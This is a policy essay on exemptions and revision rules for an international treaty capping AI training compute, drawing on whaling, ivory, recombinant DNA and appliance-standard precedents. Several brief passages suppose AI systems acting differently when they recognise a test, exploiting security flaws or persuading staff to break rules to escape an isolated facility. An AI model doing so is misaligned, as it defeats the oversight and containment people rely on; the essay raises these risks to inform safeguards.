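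The remaining option is to use existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and had openly released the weights of many of them. Their draft allows further training of such a model with up to 10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of what the hospitals want. The ozone parties approved no new halon production for 1994 because of existing stocks, and existing models could serve a similar purpose. They are more useful than stored halon because any number of hospitals can run the same model, while halon is used up in putting out a fire. But most large models were trained mainly on text, and 10^23 FLOP may be too little to teach one to read scans well.

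On these facts, the body should probably refuse the request for now and ask the hospitals to try the smaller run and an adapted existing model. If both miss clearly more cancers than the trend predicts the large run would, the hospitals will have a good case for an exemption.

### "Medical research" as a purpose

Now suppose an AI company asks for the same 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a general-purpose model for medical research. The model would learn from scientific papers, textbooks and code. Researchers would use it to suggest hypotheses, plan experiments and write software.

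The company could do better than the hospitals on the ozone criteria. It promises benefits across all of medicine, and no narrow model can provide all of them, so it can truthfully claim that no narrow substitute exists. It can also defend using very broad training data, because almost any subject might matter for medicine. The body could point to existing models of the same size, but the company would reply that they have not yet made the discoveries it hopes for. A more ambitious purpose has fewer alternatives, so the more dangerous request is more likely to pass the test.

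A model that can plan experiments and write software for medicine can probably do the same for AI research. The company may sincerely intend to do medical research, but that doesn't limit what the model can do.

A treaty therefore needs another criterion, and the draft by Scher and colleagues contains suitable wording. Its article on research allows work on specific applications if that work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". The draft's exemption clause requires only that the Director-General consider the activity safe. Adding the research article's condition to that clause would rule out the company's model and leave the hospitals' request to be judged on its merits.

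### Where the comparison with CFCs fails

A mistaken exemption did limited damage under the Protocol. An inhaler held about 20 grams of CFC, so if the parties approved a million too many, the excess was 20 tonnes, and they could approve fewer the next year. But a single exempted training run might cause the catastrophe that the AI treaty is meant to prevent. If each run independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing it, the chance that at least one of 50 runs will do so is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9 per cent. Granting fewer exemptions reduces this risk, but trimming the computation in each one may not reduce it much, because a run that is 10 per cent smaller could still produce a dangerous system.

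A patient also uses up the gas in an inhaler, whereas a trained model is a file that people can copy. At two bytes per weight, the hospitals' model would take up 100 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy could retrain it for another purpose, and would not have to report the new training if it stayed below the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP. That threshold is a three-hundredth of the computation in the original run, but the new training would build on what the model had already learned.

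Ending an exemption for AI training therefore achieves less than ending one for CFCs did. Lawful production of new CFCs for inhalers stopped when the inhaler exemptions ended, but a trained model still exists after permission to train it ends, and people can keep using it. Scher and colleagues argue that if a system can do catastrophic harm in use, governments have to control its use as well as its training. They expect controlling use to be much harder than checking whether someone is training a new model. A bad exemption could thus leave the treaty body having to control how a dangerous model is used, which the treaty was written to avoid.

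### Can supervision keep a model narrow?

Supporters of exemptions can reply that inspectors can check the training data and methods and keep the model in a supervised building, so they do not have to rely on the stated purpose.

Checking the data is the most effective of these measures. A model trained only on CT scans cannot have learned to write code or plan a project. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body's staff would get supervised access to all the training data. They could not look at all 10 trillion patches, but they could check 10,000 chosen at random. If none of those is out of place, they can be about 95 per cent confident that less than 0.03 per cent of the data is. A dishonest developer could still hide up to 3 billion fragments of text, but today's general-purpose models are trained on trillions.

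This protection weakens once the model needs language. Suppose the hospitals want to add doctors' notes, because a patient's history helps to interpret a scan, and then medical journals, because the notes refer to them. Their model starts to resemble the company's. Inspectors can estimate the amount of text by sampling the data, but nobody knows how much text an exemption should allow.

A list of approved methods does less to keep a model narrow. It would stop the hospitals from using a new, more efficient algorithm, but developers can use the same ordinary methods to build a scan reader or a chatbot, depending on the data.

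Supervised facilities are most useful for preventing copying. The hospitals could send scans to the facility and receive the results, so the weights would never have to leave. Inspectors could also examine copies of the model as training progressed, and the technical body could pause the run if they found worrying abilities. These inspections work only if the tests reveal the danger in time, and a model might behave differently under testing than in ordinary use.

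A narrow model can be harmful too. One that predicts which molecules are toxic would help chemists discard unsafe drugs, but it could also help someone choose a poison. Its weights should therefore stay in the facility, even though such a model is unlikely to lead to superintelligence.

Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that benign AI is difficult to distinguish from dangerous AI when checking compliance. The distinction is easiest to make for models that work only with images or measurements. Data checks and a secure facility could make an exemption reasonably safe for those models, but not for the company's model, because the company wants it to have broad abilities.

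### Exempting a laboratory instead of a project

A treaty could instead exempt an institution and let it decide what to train. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single international laboratory that alone would be allowed to train above the limit, which they suggest setting at 10^24 FLOP. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, includes a similar joint laboratory.

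MAGIC would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate groups under strict background checks. They would begin with models about as capable as the largest of the time, such as GPT-4, and try to redesign them to be provably safe. They would slowly move on to more capable models if they succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for new evidence. The laboratory would probably start with narrow scientific systems, for example for medicine, and general-purpose systems would follow if the early ones seemed safe enough. Hausenloy and colleagues believe that advanced systems may improve rapidly during training, so staff would watch each run constantly in case they had to abort it.

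This kind of exemption requires much more trust than one for the hospitals' run, where the treaty body examines one set of data and one use. To exempt MAGIC, the body approves the laboratory's staff, security and rules, then relies on them for projects that nobody has yet proposed.

The main objection is that the danger does not depend on who trains the system. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, an international laboratory does not know either. Scher and colleagues similarly point out that neither regulators nor international standards bodies know how to align advanced AI with human values. Also, if the laboratory's defenders can show that runs of 10^25 FLOP are safe, governments will want such runs for their own projects, and if they cannot, it is hard to see why the laboratory should go ahead.

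The defenders could answer that a run may be safe in an isolated building but unsafe elsewhere. Biologists already use high-security laboratories to study viruses that would be too dangerous to handle in an ordinary hospital. The comparison is useful but limited, because an AI system, unlike a virus, might find a flaw in the security software or persuade a technician to break the rules. Isolation is therefore least reliable for the systems that most need it.

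But some of the danger does depend on who is in charge. A company that fears its rivals may skip tests that a laboratory with no rivals would have time to run. Such a laboratory may also guard its weights better than dozens of companies would. MAGIC should therefore appeal to people who think haste and theft cause most of the risk, but not to those who think the main problem is ignorance about how to control such systems, because a patient and well-guarded laboratory could still build something it cannot control.

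MAGIC's research could be dangerous even if its models never escaped. Hausenloy and colleagues explain that the laboratory might invent ways to get the same abilities from smaller models. If those methods became public, other developers could use them to make the largest existing models much more capable. So the laboratory would have to vet its research before sharing it, even with member states. But secrecy and centralisation could slow safety research, so Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction, though this would be harder to secure.

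MAGIC would also have a conflict of interest. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposes rules under which companies would have to satisfy a regulator that their riskier systems were safe, even those below the limit. MAGIC would set the limit for everyone else and, like the agency in Miotti's treaty, would help to judge its own safety. It might keep the limit low to protect its monopoly, or judge its own work too leniently. A separate body should set the limit and judge MAGIC's safety.

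A more limited exemption would be easier to defend. The treaty could let the laboratory redesign models no more capable than existing ones, and require a new vote before each further step. A FLOP limit alone would not keep the models at that level, because the laboratory's scientists would be looking for better methods. Outside inspectors would therefore have to test the models during training. Scher and colleagues would wait longer, and mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions, alongside years of success in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

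### Conditions missing from the drafts

Each exemption should name a training run and cap its computation. The treaty body should also limit how many exemptions it grants each year, because the risks from exempted runs add up. It should grant only one exemption for each need. If ten hospital groups want a model to read the same kind of scan, they can share one. The body could make sharing a condition of the exemption, and later applicants would then have to show why the existing model does not suit them.

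An AI exemption should also expire, as the ozone exemptions did. It needs a deadline for the developer to finish training and a date on which permission to use the model lapses unless the body renews it. If permission lapses, the facility should delete the weights or lock them away.

The body should publish its reasons for each exemption, along with the purpose, the FLOP allowed and the alternatives the applicant tried. It can withhold patient data and details of training methods. If one group of hospitals succeeds with a smaller model, published reasons make it harder for the next group to claim that no such model exists.

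The treaty bodies could presumably attach most of these conditions to individual exemptions, but the drafts that allow exemptions do not require them to:

| Condition | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum computation | None | None | None |
| Expiry date | None | None | None |
| Published reasons | None | None | None |
| Proof that alternatives fall short | None | None | None |
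| Model must stay narrow | No | No, although the article on research draws this line | No, general-purpose systems follow narrow ones |
| Inspection of the data | Guaranteed only for runs up to 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Left to the laboratory |
| Rules for the finished weights | None in the exemption clause | None in the exemption clause | Isolated facility, with safety checks before release |

The reporting clause in the If Anyone Builds It draft has a fixed upper figure, which creates a gap in inspection. Inspectors would be guaranteed access to the data for a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, but the exemption clause provides only for "oversight" of the hospitals' run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

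## What happened when other restrictions came up for relaxation?

A body's formal power to relax a restriction has been a poor predictor of whether the restriction lasts. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) could have restored commercial whaling quotas at any meeting since 1986 and never has. The US Department of Energy is not allowed to weaken its efficiency standards for appliances, but Congress cancelled three of them in 2025. Two other authorities did use their power to relax restrictions. The parties to the wildlife trade convention twice allowed ivory sales, with disputed effects on poaching, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) removed most of its restrictions on genetic engineering within about six years.

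### The whaling moratorium

The 1946 whaling convention lets its member governments, voting in the International Whaling Commission (IWC), change catch limits with three quarters of the votes cast and no new ratification. In 1982 they voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set every commercial limit to zero from the 1985/86 season. Many members thought estimates of whale numbers were too uncertain to support any quota.

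The IWC had to keep the ban under review "based upon the best scientific advice", according to the text reproduced by the California Coastal Commission (2010). By 1990 at the latest, it had to assess the ban's effects on whale stocks and "consider modification of this provision". It did not have to change the limits, which stayed at zero if the members disagreed.

Restoring whaling quotas required the same three-quarters majority as ending them, so after 1982 the voting rule favored opponents of whaling instead of supporters. Opponents had needed 24 of the 32 votes cast and got 25. Supporters would now need three quarters of the votes to restore quotas, and nine votes out of 32 could stop them. In July 1990, the year of the promised review, the members substituted new dates in the catch tables, according to the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation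 of Whaling, 1946 Amendments to the Schedule* (1990).

#### A method for setting quotas

The IWC's scientists developed the Revised Management Procedure, which seemed to be what the moratorium called for. It calculates a catch limit from past catches and repeated surveys of whale numbers, and allows no catch from a stock estimated to be below 54 per cent of its original size. The scientists tested it by repeatedly simulating a century of whaling, including cases with biased surveys or false catch records.

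The members did not adopt the method in 1993, although the scientists had recommended it unanimously. Philip Hammond, the chairman of the Scientific Committee, resigned in protest. The members accepted the method in 1994 but would not use it to set quotas until they had also agreed on inspection and enforcement. Their talks on those two issues reached an impasse in 2006.

Whaling countries saw this as bad faith, and some governments did oppose whaling on ethical grounds, whatever the size of the stocks. But there was also a good reason to insist on inspection, since a sound formula is of little use if countries misreport the numbers that go into it. In the 1990s, Russian scientists began to reveal that Soviet fleets had hidden catches of nearly 180,000 whales from the IWC.

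A treaty body that can raise a compute limit could get stuck in the same way. Even if research showed that runs of 10^25 FLOP are safe when developers follow certain precautions, some governments might refuse to raise the limit because they do not trust the inspections. Others might object to more capable AI for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as unemployment, so safety research would not change their votes.

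#### Objections, permits and Japan's exit

The whaling convention lets a government avoid a new limit by objecting within a set period, usually ninety days. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium. Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections, Japan under American pressure over fishing rights. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland, which had not objected, left the IWC in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a reservation against the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

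This right to object probably made the zero limit easier to adopt, because the countries most opposed to the limit could ignore it. The same right would be far more dangerous in a compute treaty, where one country's training run might endanger all the others. Under either of the 2025 AI treaties, a party that could not accept the limit would have to withdraw and give up its large chip clusters.

Japan instead used an exemption in Article VIII of the whaling convention, which lets each government issue its own permits to kill whales for scientific research. The article also requires whalers to process the carcasses, so the meat can be sold. Japan began research whaling in the Antarctic in the 1987/88 season. JARPA II, the programme it started there in 2005, had an annual target of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpback whales.

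Australia challenged JARPA II, Japan's Antarctic whaling programme, at the International Court of Justice, which ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4 in March 2014. The judges accepted that the programme could broadly count as scientific research, but found that its design, including the number of whales to be killed, was not reasonable in relation to its stated aims. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under the programme since 2005 and could point to only two peer-reviewed papers based on it. Japan cancelled JARPA II, then began a smaller Antarctic programme in 2015.

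Article VIII was weak because it let governments grant their own exemptions. The methyl bromide exemptions had a milder version of this problem, because each state judged for itself whether its market would suffer. The AI drafts that allow exemptions are safer because they leave the decision to an international body. Even so, the whaling judgment came nine years after JARPA II began, and a similar delay in correcting a bad AI exemption would be much too long.

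In September 2018 the IWC rejected, by 41 votes to 27, a Japanese proposal that would have opened a way back to commercial quotas. Japan did not have even a simple majority. It left the IWC on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day, in its own waters only. It ended its Antarctic hunt and said it would calculate its catch limits by the method IWC members had accepted in 1994, which thus came into commercial use outside the IWC.

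### Stronger evidence to relax than to restrict

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) is the closest precedent for requiring more evidence to loosen a restriction than to tighten it. It bans commercial trade in species on its Appendix I and allows regulated trade in those on Appendix II. In Berne in 1976, the parties adopted separate resolutions on adding and deleting species, both of which appear in CITES's list of repealed texts.

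Under the Berne criteria, the parties could protect a species on fairly informal evidence that it was in trouble. To remove the protection, they needed stronger evidence, including at least a well-documented population survey, a trend that showed recovery and an analysis of the likely trade. The reasoning was similar to the case for a low compute limit, in that the harm could be irreversible if trade drove a species to extinction.

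By 1992 the parties had concluded that the Berne criteria were not an adequate basis for changing the lists, according to CITES's *Explanation of the Proposed Amendments to Resolution Conf. 9.24*. In comments that CITES recorded, the United States preferred to repair the parts of the criteria that had proved inadequate. New Zealand feared that new criteria would deter small Pacific states from proposing species for protection, because those states knew little about the status of their species.

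The criteria the parties adopted in 1994 kept some of the asymmetry. CITES's *Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP16)* allows a species to leave the lists only in accordance with precautionary measures. An Appendix I species must first move to Appendix II, where the parties monitor the effects of trade before they consider removing it. A compute treaty could similarly raise the limit in steps and require an observation period after each one.

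#### The ivory sales

The parties to CITES banned international trade in ivory in 1989 by moving the African elephant to Appendix I. Southern African countries with large herds objected that they were paying to protect elephants and storing ivory they couldn't sell. In 1997 the parties moved the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe back to Appendix II and approved a single sale from government stocks. Japan bought about 50 tonnes in 1999. In 2008 those three countries and South Africa sold about 102 tonnes to China and Japan.

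Supporters of the second sale hoped legal ivory would lower the price and put poachers out of business. The member states approved it unanimously, and many economists had thought it was the right thing to do, as the economist Solomon Hsiang points out in Save the Elephants' *legal ivory sale drove dramatic increase in elephant poaching study shows*.

Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, found that elephant poaching jumped after the legal ivory sale. They used an event study, which looks for a sudden change at the date of an event. Their data came from sites in Africa and Asia where rangers record each elephant carcass they find and whether poachers killed the animal. The poached share of carcasses is a more reliable measure than the number, which rises when rangers search harder.

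Hsiang and Sekar estimate that illegal ivory production rose by 66 per cent, according to NBER's *Did a Legal Ivory Sale Increase Smuggling and Poaching?*. If poaching rose that much at a site where rangers usually find 30 poached elephants for every 70 that died of other causes, and other deaths did not change, they would find about 50 for every 70, and the poached share would go from 30 to 42 per cent. Seizures of ivory leaving African countries also rose, from 4.8 to 8.4 per country per year.

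There are two likely mechanisms. Legal ivory was more visible in shops, which may have attracted buyers who would not knowingly have bought illegal ivory. It also gave smugglers cover, because officials could not easily tell legal ivory from illegal. Princeton University's *After legal-ivory experiment, black markets thrive from greater demand, less risk* (2016) calls this "masquerading". China's legal market stayed open until the end of 2017, so smugglers had this cover for nine years after a single sale.

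The study's main weakness is that it has no unaffected group of elephants for comparison, because the sale might have affected every site at once. Something else that changed around 2008 could therefore have caused the jump. Hsiang and Sekar looked for the same pattern in natural elephant deaths, the poaching of other species and Chinese purchases of other precious materials, and did not find it. This makes a general boom in Chinese luxury spending a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out some other change specific to ivory.

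Fiona Underwood, a statistician who had worked on the elephant data, published a critique of how the study combined and weighted the sites. Some sites report a few carcasses a year and others hundreds, so an average that counts them equally can give very small samples too much influence. Hsiang and Sekar replied that the jump also appeared under other reasonable weightings. In a 2007 paper, Bulte, Damania and van Kooten found little evidence that the 1999 sale had increased poaching. The 2008 sale plausibly did harm, and the timing supports this, but the evidence comes from one event and the size of the effect is uncertain.

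Illegal training runs could masquerade as legal ones too. If the limit rose from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, more companies would lawfully own large clusters, and an illegal run would be harder to pick out. The danger is smaller where inspectors must approve each run on site, because they see the training itself, while a customs officer sees only a tusk with a certificate. The ivory sale also affected countries and traders that had no permission to sell. A treaty body judging whether an increase is safe should therefore consider evasion as well as the newly permitted models.

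The parties did not treat the first two ivory sales as a commitment to allow more. In 2016 they rejected proposals from Namibia and Zimbabwe to loosen controls on their ivory trade.

### The recombinant DNA guidelines

Restrictions on recombinant DNA were relaxed much further. Of the four sets of restrictions, only these grew out of fear of an accidental catastrophe. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. Leading researchers called for a voluntary pause in 1974, and in June 1976 NIH issued guidelines for the research it funded.

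The guidelines banned some experiments outright, such as cloning the genes for botulinum toxin. The rest required two kinds of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks. Biological containment ran from EK1, a standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* called K-12, to EK3, a strain that tests had shown could not survive outside the laboratory. A biologist who wanted to clone random pieces of mouse DNA needed P3 and EK2. By 1980 most such work needed only P1 and EK1.

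#### What persuaded the regulators

Specialists in infectious disease made the first major assessment at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. They reviewed trials in which volunteers had swallowed K-12 and it had failed to settle in the gut. In other experiments, K-12 had not become dangerous even when researchers gave it genes that help *E. coli* cause disease. The meeting's chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported that the participants thought inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. Virologists who met at Ascot, England, in January 1978 judged that cloning pieces of a virus in K-12 was generally no more dangerous than working with the virus itself.

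NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978, partly because of these meetings. Israel, Chan, Rowe and Martin then tested the risk directly in a P4 laboratory. They put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria. The living bacteria did not infect the mice, they reported in *Science* in 1979. NIH lowered the requirements for most K-12 experiments in January 1980 and simplified the guidelines again in 1982.

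Some critics thought that these experiments were too narrow. Researchers had infected mice by injecting some of the joined DNA in other forms, and Rosenberg and Simon asked in *Nature* in 1979 whether the recent experiments had covered all the risks. After Falmouth, some participants complained that Gorbach's summary overlooked the possibility of K-12 passing its new DNA to hardier bacteria. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the scientists who wanted to do the research had too much influence over which hazards counted. NIH also had a stake in the outcome, since it funded much of the work it was regulating.

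No known epidemic has come from this research, which supports the regulators' judgement. But they could not have known this when they relaxed the rules, and a good outcome would not resolve the critics' complaint about the process.

The regulators' problem was easier than a treaty body's would be in three ways. They could study a single weak strain that thousands of laboratories used, and what they learned about it carried over from one experiment to the next. They could test a frightening possibility on mice in a sealed room. And the strain's inability to survive in the gut did not depend on whether it was being tested. Results from a model trained with 10^24 FLOP may be weak evidence about one trained with 10^25, and a capable model might behave differently when it recognises a test.

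The order in which NIH acted is still a useful precedent. It started with strict rules but kept its most secure laboratories available for experiments that could settle the polyoma question. An early ban without that exception would have left the question open. The AI equivalent would be a narrow exemption for supervised safety experiments, decided before anyone proposes raising the general limit.

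### Appliance standards that cannot be weakened

US law gives the Department of Energy almost entirely one-way authority over efficiency standards. The department sets minimum standards for more than sixty kinds of appliances and equipment and must review each one about every six years. Under the law's anti-backsliding provision, it may tighten a standard or leave it alone, but it may not permit a product to use more energy (Congressional Research Service, *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act*, 2026).

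The first big test concerned air conditioners. In January 2001, at the end of the Clinton administration, the department published a standard of SEER 13. SEER, the seasonal energy efficiency ratio, measures how much cooling a unit delivers for the electricity it uses. A SEER 13 unit needs about 8 per cent less electricity than a SEER 12 unit for the same cooling. The Bush administration lowered the standard to SEER 12 in May 2002, before the new standard had taken effect.

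The department argued that the bar did not apply until a standard took effect, and that it could choose when that happened, according to Columbia Law School's case summary, *NRDC v. Abraham*. In January 2004 a federal appeals court rejected this argument, holding that the bar applies as soon as the department publishes a standard, even though manufacturers have years to comply. The ruling restored SEER 13 for January 2006, a 30 per cent increase on the standard then in force, according to EIA's *13 SEER Standard for Central Air Conditioners and Heat Pumps*. BuildingGreen's *Air-Conditioner SEER 13 Standard Now Final* (2004) reported that the department and the manufacturers decided not to appeal.

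#### The rollback proposals of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the department announced a much broader rollback, with 24 actions on water and energy standards. One of its several arguments for why the bar did not apply was that the bar protects only the standards Congress wrote into the statute, so the department may undo those it added later. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025) notes that this seems to conflict with the 2004 ruling. The department's position on water use may be stronger. When another appeals court struck down a rule on dishwashers and laundry machines as arbitrary, it remarked that nothing in the statute's text indicates that the department may regulate water use in such appliances.

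So far the bar appears to have held. By September 2026 the department had not completed any of its 17 proposed rescissions of product standards, according to an advocate of the standards quoted in The Western Journal's *Biden's DOE Set Invasive Rules Over Your Stove, Furnace, and Washer*. In November, *DOE Energy Efficiency Rollbacks Portend Clashes With States* (Lev, Hodges and Neal, 2026) still described the department as "considering" cutbacks. The bar may not be the only reason for the delay. Several states are ready to sue, and manufacturers that have invested in efficient products are uneasy about competitors that have not, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump administration moves to gut energy efficiency rules for home appliances*.

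The bar did not bind Congress, which in 2025 revoked three recent standards, for gas water heaters, walk-in coolers and commercial refrigerators. It used a law that lets simple majorities in both houses cancel a new regulation with the president's signature. That law forbids an agency to reissue a rule that is substantially the same, so the department cannot simply restore those standards later. The House has since passed a bill that would let the department revoke standards itself.

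The department also found ways to be more lenient without lowering a standard:

- It announced in May 2026 that it would not seek penalties under its standards for commercial water heaters on equipment made before October 2027.
- It completed two rules that ended regulation of particular products, one by repealing the definition of a showerhead.
- It withdrew a standard for electric motors that an official had signed but the department had not yet published. Utility Dive reports that the standard was expected to save businesses up to 56 billion dollars.

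The motor standard shows that when a cut becomes permanent on publication, its opponents have a strong incentive to stop it before it is published. A treaty body that can only lower compute limits should therefore expect the hardest lobbying just before each vote to lower them.

A July 2026 proposal would slow future tightening by requiring a new standard to cut a product's energy use by 10 per cent or save a very large total amount of energy over thirty years. The Congressional Research Service found that an earlier, different threshold would have blocked 14 of the 26 standards the department completed between 2013 and 2017. Those 14 accounted for 8 per cent of the energy saved. Leaving an appliance standard unchanged only forgoes some savings, but a compute limit becomes less strict in effect if it stays the same while algorithms improve.

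The record doesn't show whether permanence made the department reluctant to tighten standards, as the argument about option value predicts. The department was late with 33 required rulemakings in 2021, about half its inventory, but it blames a schedule it cannot keep up with. It has also continued to issue stricter standards under governments that wanted them.

### Did the power to relax predict relaxation?

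| Restriction | Who could relax it | What they did | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling | The IWC, by three quarters of the votes | Restored no commercial quotas | Objections, research permits and Japan's exit |
| Ivory | The CITES parties, by two thirds of the votes | Allowed sales in 1999 and 2008 | Smuggling, perhaps helped by the 2008 sale |
| Recombinant DNA | NIH, after expert advice and public comment | Relaxed the guidelines in stages from 1978 | The guidelines did not bind privately funded research |
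| Appliances | Congress, but not the department | Congress revoked three standards | Weaker enforcement and narrower coverage |

Having the power to relax restrictions mattered only somewhat. Of the four bodies that had it, one relaxed its rules thoroughly, another did so twice for limited quantities, and a third never restored commercial quotas. The fourth, the parties to the Montreal Protocol, seldom loosened their limits except through exemptions. The one body without the power has not yet directly weakened a product standard.

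The number of parties that had to agree seems to explain more. NIH could act on its own after consulting, while the IWC needed the support of three quarters of governments that disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. The agreement by Scher and colleagues has two vetoes, so it looks more like the whaling convention than like NIH, and increases under it would probably be rare. The eight votes required by the If Anyone Builds It draft would be a much lower barrier.

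It also mattered whether the evidence answered the objection. The experiments on K-12 addressed the fear that had produced the guidelines, and most biologists accepted the results. The whaling scientists answered the question about stocks, but by then opponents were concerned about cheating or about killing whales at all. Interests could also explain these outcomes. The biologists who judged the evidence wanted to do the research, while most IWC members had no whaling industry and lost nothing by keeping the ban. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of good evidence from that of interests.

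These four cases are also not a random sample. Each became well known because people fought over it for years, so restrictions that were dropped quickly or accepted by everyone are underrepresented. Including the US government's pause on funding for certain experiments on dangerous viruses, which lasted from October 2014 to December 2017, would add another relaxation to the tally. Whaling and ivory involve many of the same governments and campaign groups, so they are not fully independent. The only example of one-way authority is domestic, and an ordinary legislature can override that bar far more easily than states can amend a treaty.

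The most serious gap in these cases is that none of the decisions to relax a restriction led to a global catastrophe, and only the biologists had feared one. We would learn more about the danger of raising a compute limit from a case where authorities lifted a restriction on convincing evidence and the results were disastrous than from any of these.

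## How would the rule change what states and developers do?

A revision clause can change behaviour even if the treaty body never uses it, because developers and governments plan around what they expect the body to do. The table compares how three rules would probably affect five of their choices.

| Choice | One-way authority | Treaty ceiling | Two-way authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an efficiency gain | Concealment pays, and a mistaken cut is permanent | Concealment pays, but the body can correct a mistaken cut | Same as under a ceiling |
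| Doing safety research | Worthwhile if it prevents a cut | Can also reverse a cut | Can also lift the limit above the original figure |
| Keeping chips and staff ready | Little reason | Some reason after a cut | Most reason |
| Joining and staying | States bargain for a high opening limit | States bargain for a high ceiling | Attracts states that fear being stuck, deters those that fear a rise |
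| Lobbying | Heaviest before each cut | Before cuts, then for reversing them | Continuous, in both directions |

### Reporting an efficiency gain

A developer that trains at the limit of 10^24 FLOP might find a method that needs only a third of the computation for the same capability. If it conceals the method, its next run at the limit will be as capable as a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have been before. If it reports the method, the body will want to cut the limit to about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the developer's next model will be no better than its last. That run will cost perhaps 700,000 dollars less, but the saving is trivial compared with the value of a better model. The developer therefore has a reason to conceal the method unless the treaty penalizes concealment or rewards reporting.

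Developers benefit from hiding a more efficient method under all three rules, because each rule lets the body lower the limit in response. Making the cut permanent adds almost nothing to this incentive if the body has measured the gain correctly, since the method will work just as well in ten years and the body will still need the cut to offset it. A later increase would not remove the incentive either. If safety research persuaded the body to permit ten times as much capability, a developer with a secret threefold gain could still get three times what the body meant to allow.

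A permanent cut causes problems when a gain turns out to be smaller than it first looked. Suppose the method saves two thirds of the computation in small trials but only one third in large runs. The right limit is then about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and a cut to 3.3 × 10^23 halves the capability the body meant to permit. The body can correct this at the next review if it has two-way authority or works under a treaty ceiling, but not if it has one-way authority. Under one-way authority, even an honest developer therefore has a reason to withhold an early result until it is certain, and the limit is too loose in the meantime.

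A cut also affects rivals who don't have the method. If the developer reports the size of its gain but keeps the details secret, it keeps its former capability while everyone else drops to a third of theirs. This gives developers a reason to report gains and to exaggerate them. The body could remove the advantage by sharing the method, but that would spread the kind of knowledge the treaty tries to contain.

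Inspection probably does more to limit the concealment of training methods than any revision rule could. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved methods, so a secret method is mainly useful below that threshold. A method that tripled efficiency would let an unmonitored run match one of 3 × 10^22 FLOP, but matching a run at the limit would take a hundredfold gain.

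The harder problem is that the research may be illegal, so reporting it would mean confessing to a crime. In a post on countries that stay outside the agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes interviews with researchers, auditors inside selected organisations, and protection and asylum for whistleblowers. An amnesty and a cash reward for people who report an accidental discovery would also help, and the reward, unlike a higher limit, wouldn't make anyone's model more dangerous.

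### Safety research and its exaggeration

The prospect of a higher limit encourages safety research, much as the prospect of a patent encourages invention, but a general increase benefits every developer, including those that did not fund the research. Suppose a research programme costs 300 million dollars and would justify an increase worth 2 billion to the whole industry. A developer with a tenth of the market would gain only 200 million and would not fund the programme, while one with a fifth would gain 400 million and would. The research would therefore be done by the largest developers, which also have the most to gain from a result that supports an increase.

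An exemption for the developer that did the work would solve the funding problem, because that developer would keep the whole benefit. The developer would also have a stronger reason to overstate its results.

A developer could overstate a system's safety without lying. If a system is dangerous and each of twenty independent tests has a 5 per cent chance of missing the danger, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one test finds nothing wrong. The developer could publish that test and withhold the others. The treaty body would have to see every test and pay for some of its own.

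One-way authority wouldn't remove this temptation. Developers would still gain from persuading the body that the present limit is safe, because that could prevent a cut, and they would have more at stake if the cut were permanent. But they would lose a reason to find out whether anything above the present limit is safe. If the body could raise the limit again after a cut, up to a ceiling set by the treaty, developers would keep that reason until the limit returned to the ceiling.

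### Staying ready for a higher limit

A developer that expects the limit to rise has a reason to keep the chips and staff it would need for larger training runs. These would also let its government break out of the treaty quickly. At the speed used earlier for an H100, a state would need about 230 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP with 5,000 of them in one place, but only about twelve days with 100,000. Inspectors or foreign intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of noticing the 230-day run.

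Most owners of AI chips would keep them under any of the three rules, however, because the drafts let people go on using existing models. Chips that run a chatbot can quickly be switched to an illegal training run if the connections between them are fast enough. The hope of a higher limit would add only slightly to the stock of chips. Chips also go out of date, so it makes little sense to buy them now for an increase that might come in seven years.

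People who know how to manage very large training runs have much less to do if such runs are illegal, and a company that sees no prospect of a higher limit will eventually stop paying them. If the treaty body could raise limits as well as lower them, the company might keep the team together. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests funded positions in safer research for former AI developers, partly because this would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire. These positions would disperse the teams under either rule, though the researchers would keep their expertise.

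Governments may want a reserve of chips and experts anyway, in case another country cheats. A ban on increases does nothing about that motive.

### Why an escape clause should cost something

Trade negotiators have long dealt with treaties that governments may later find too strict. Almost all trade agreements let a country temporarily suspend some of its promises without violating the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) uses a formal model to explain why governments accept these escape clauses.

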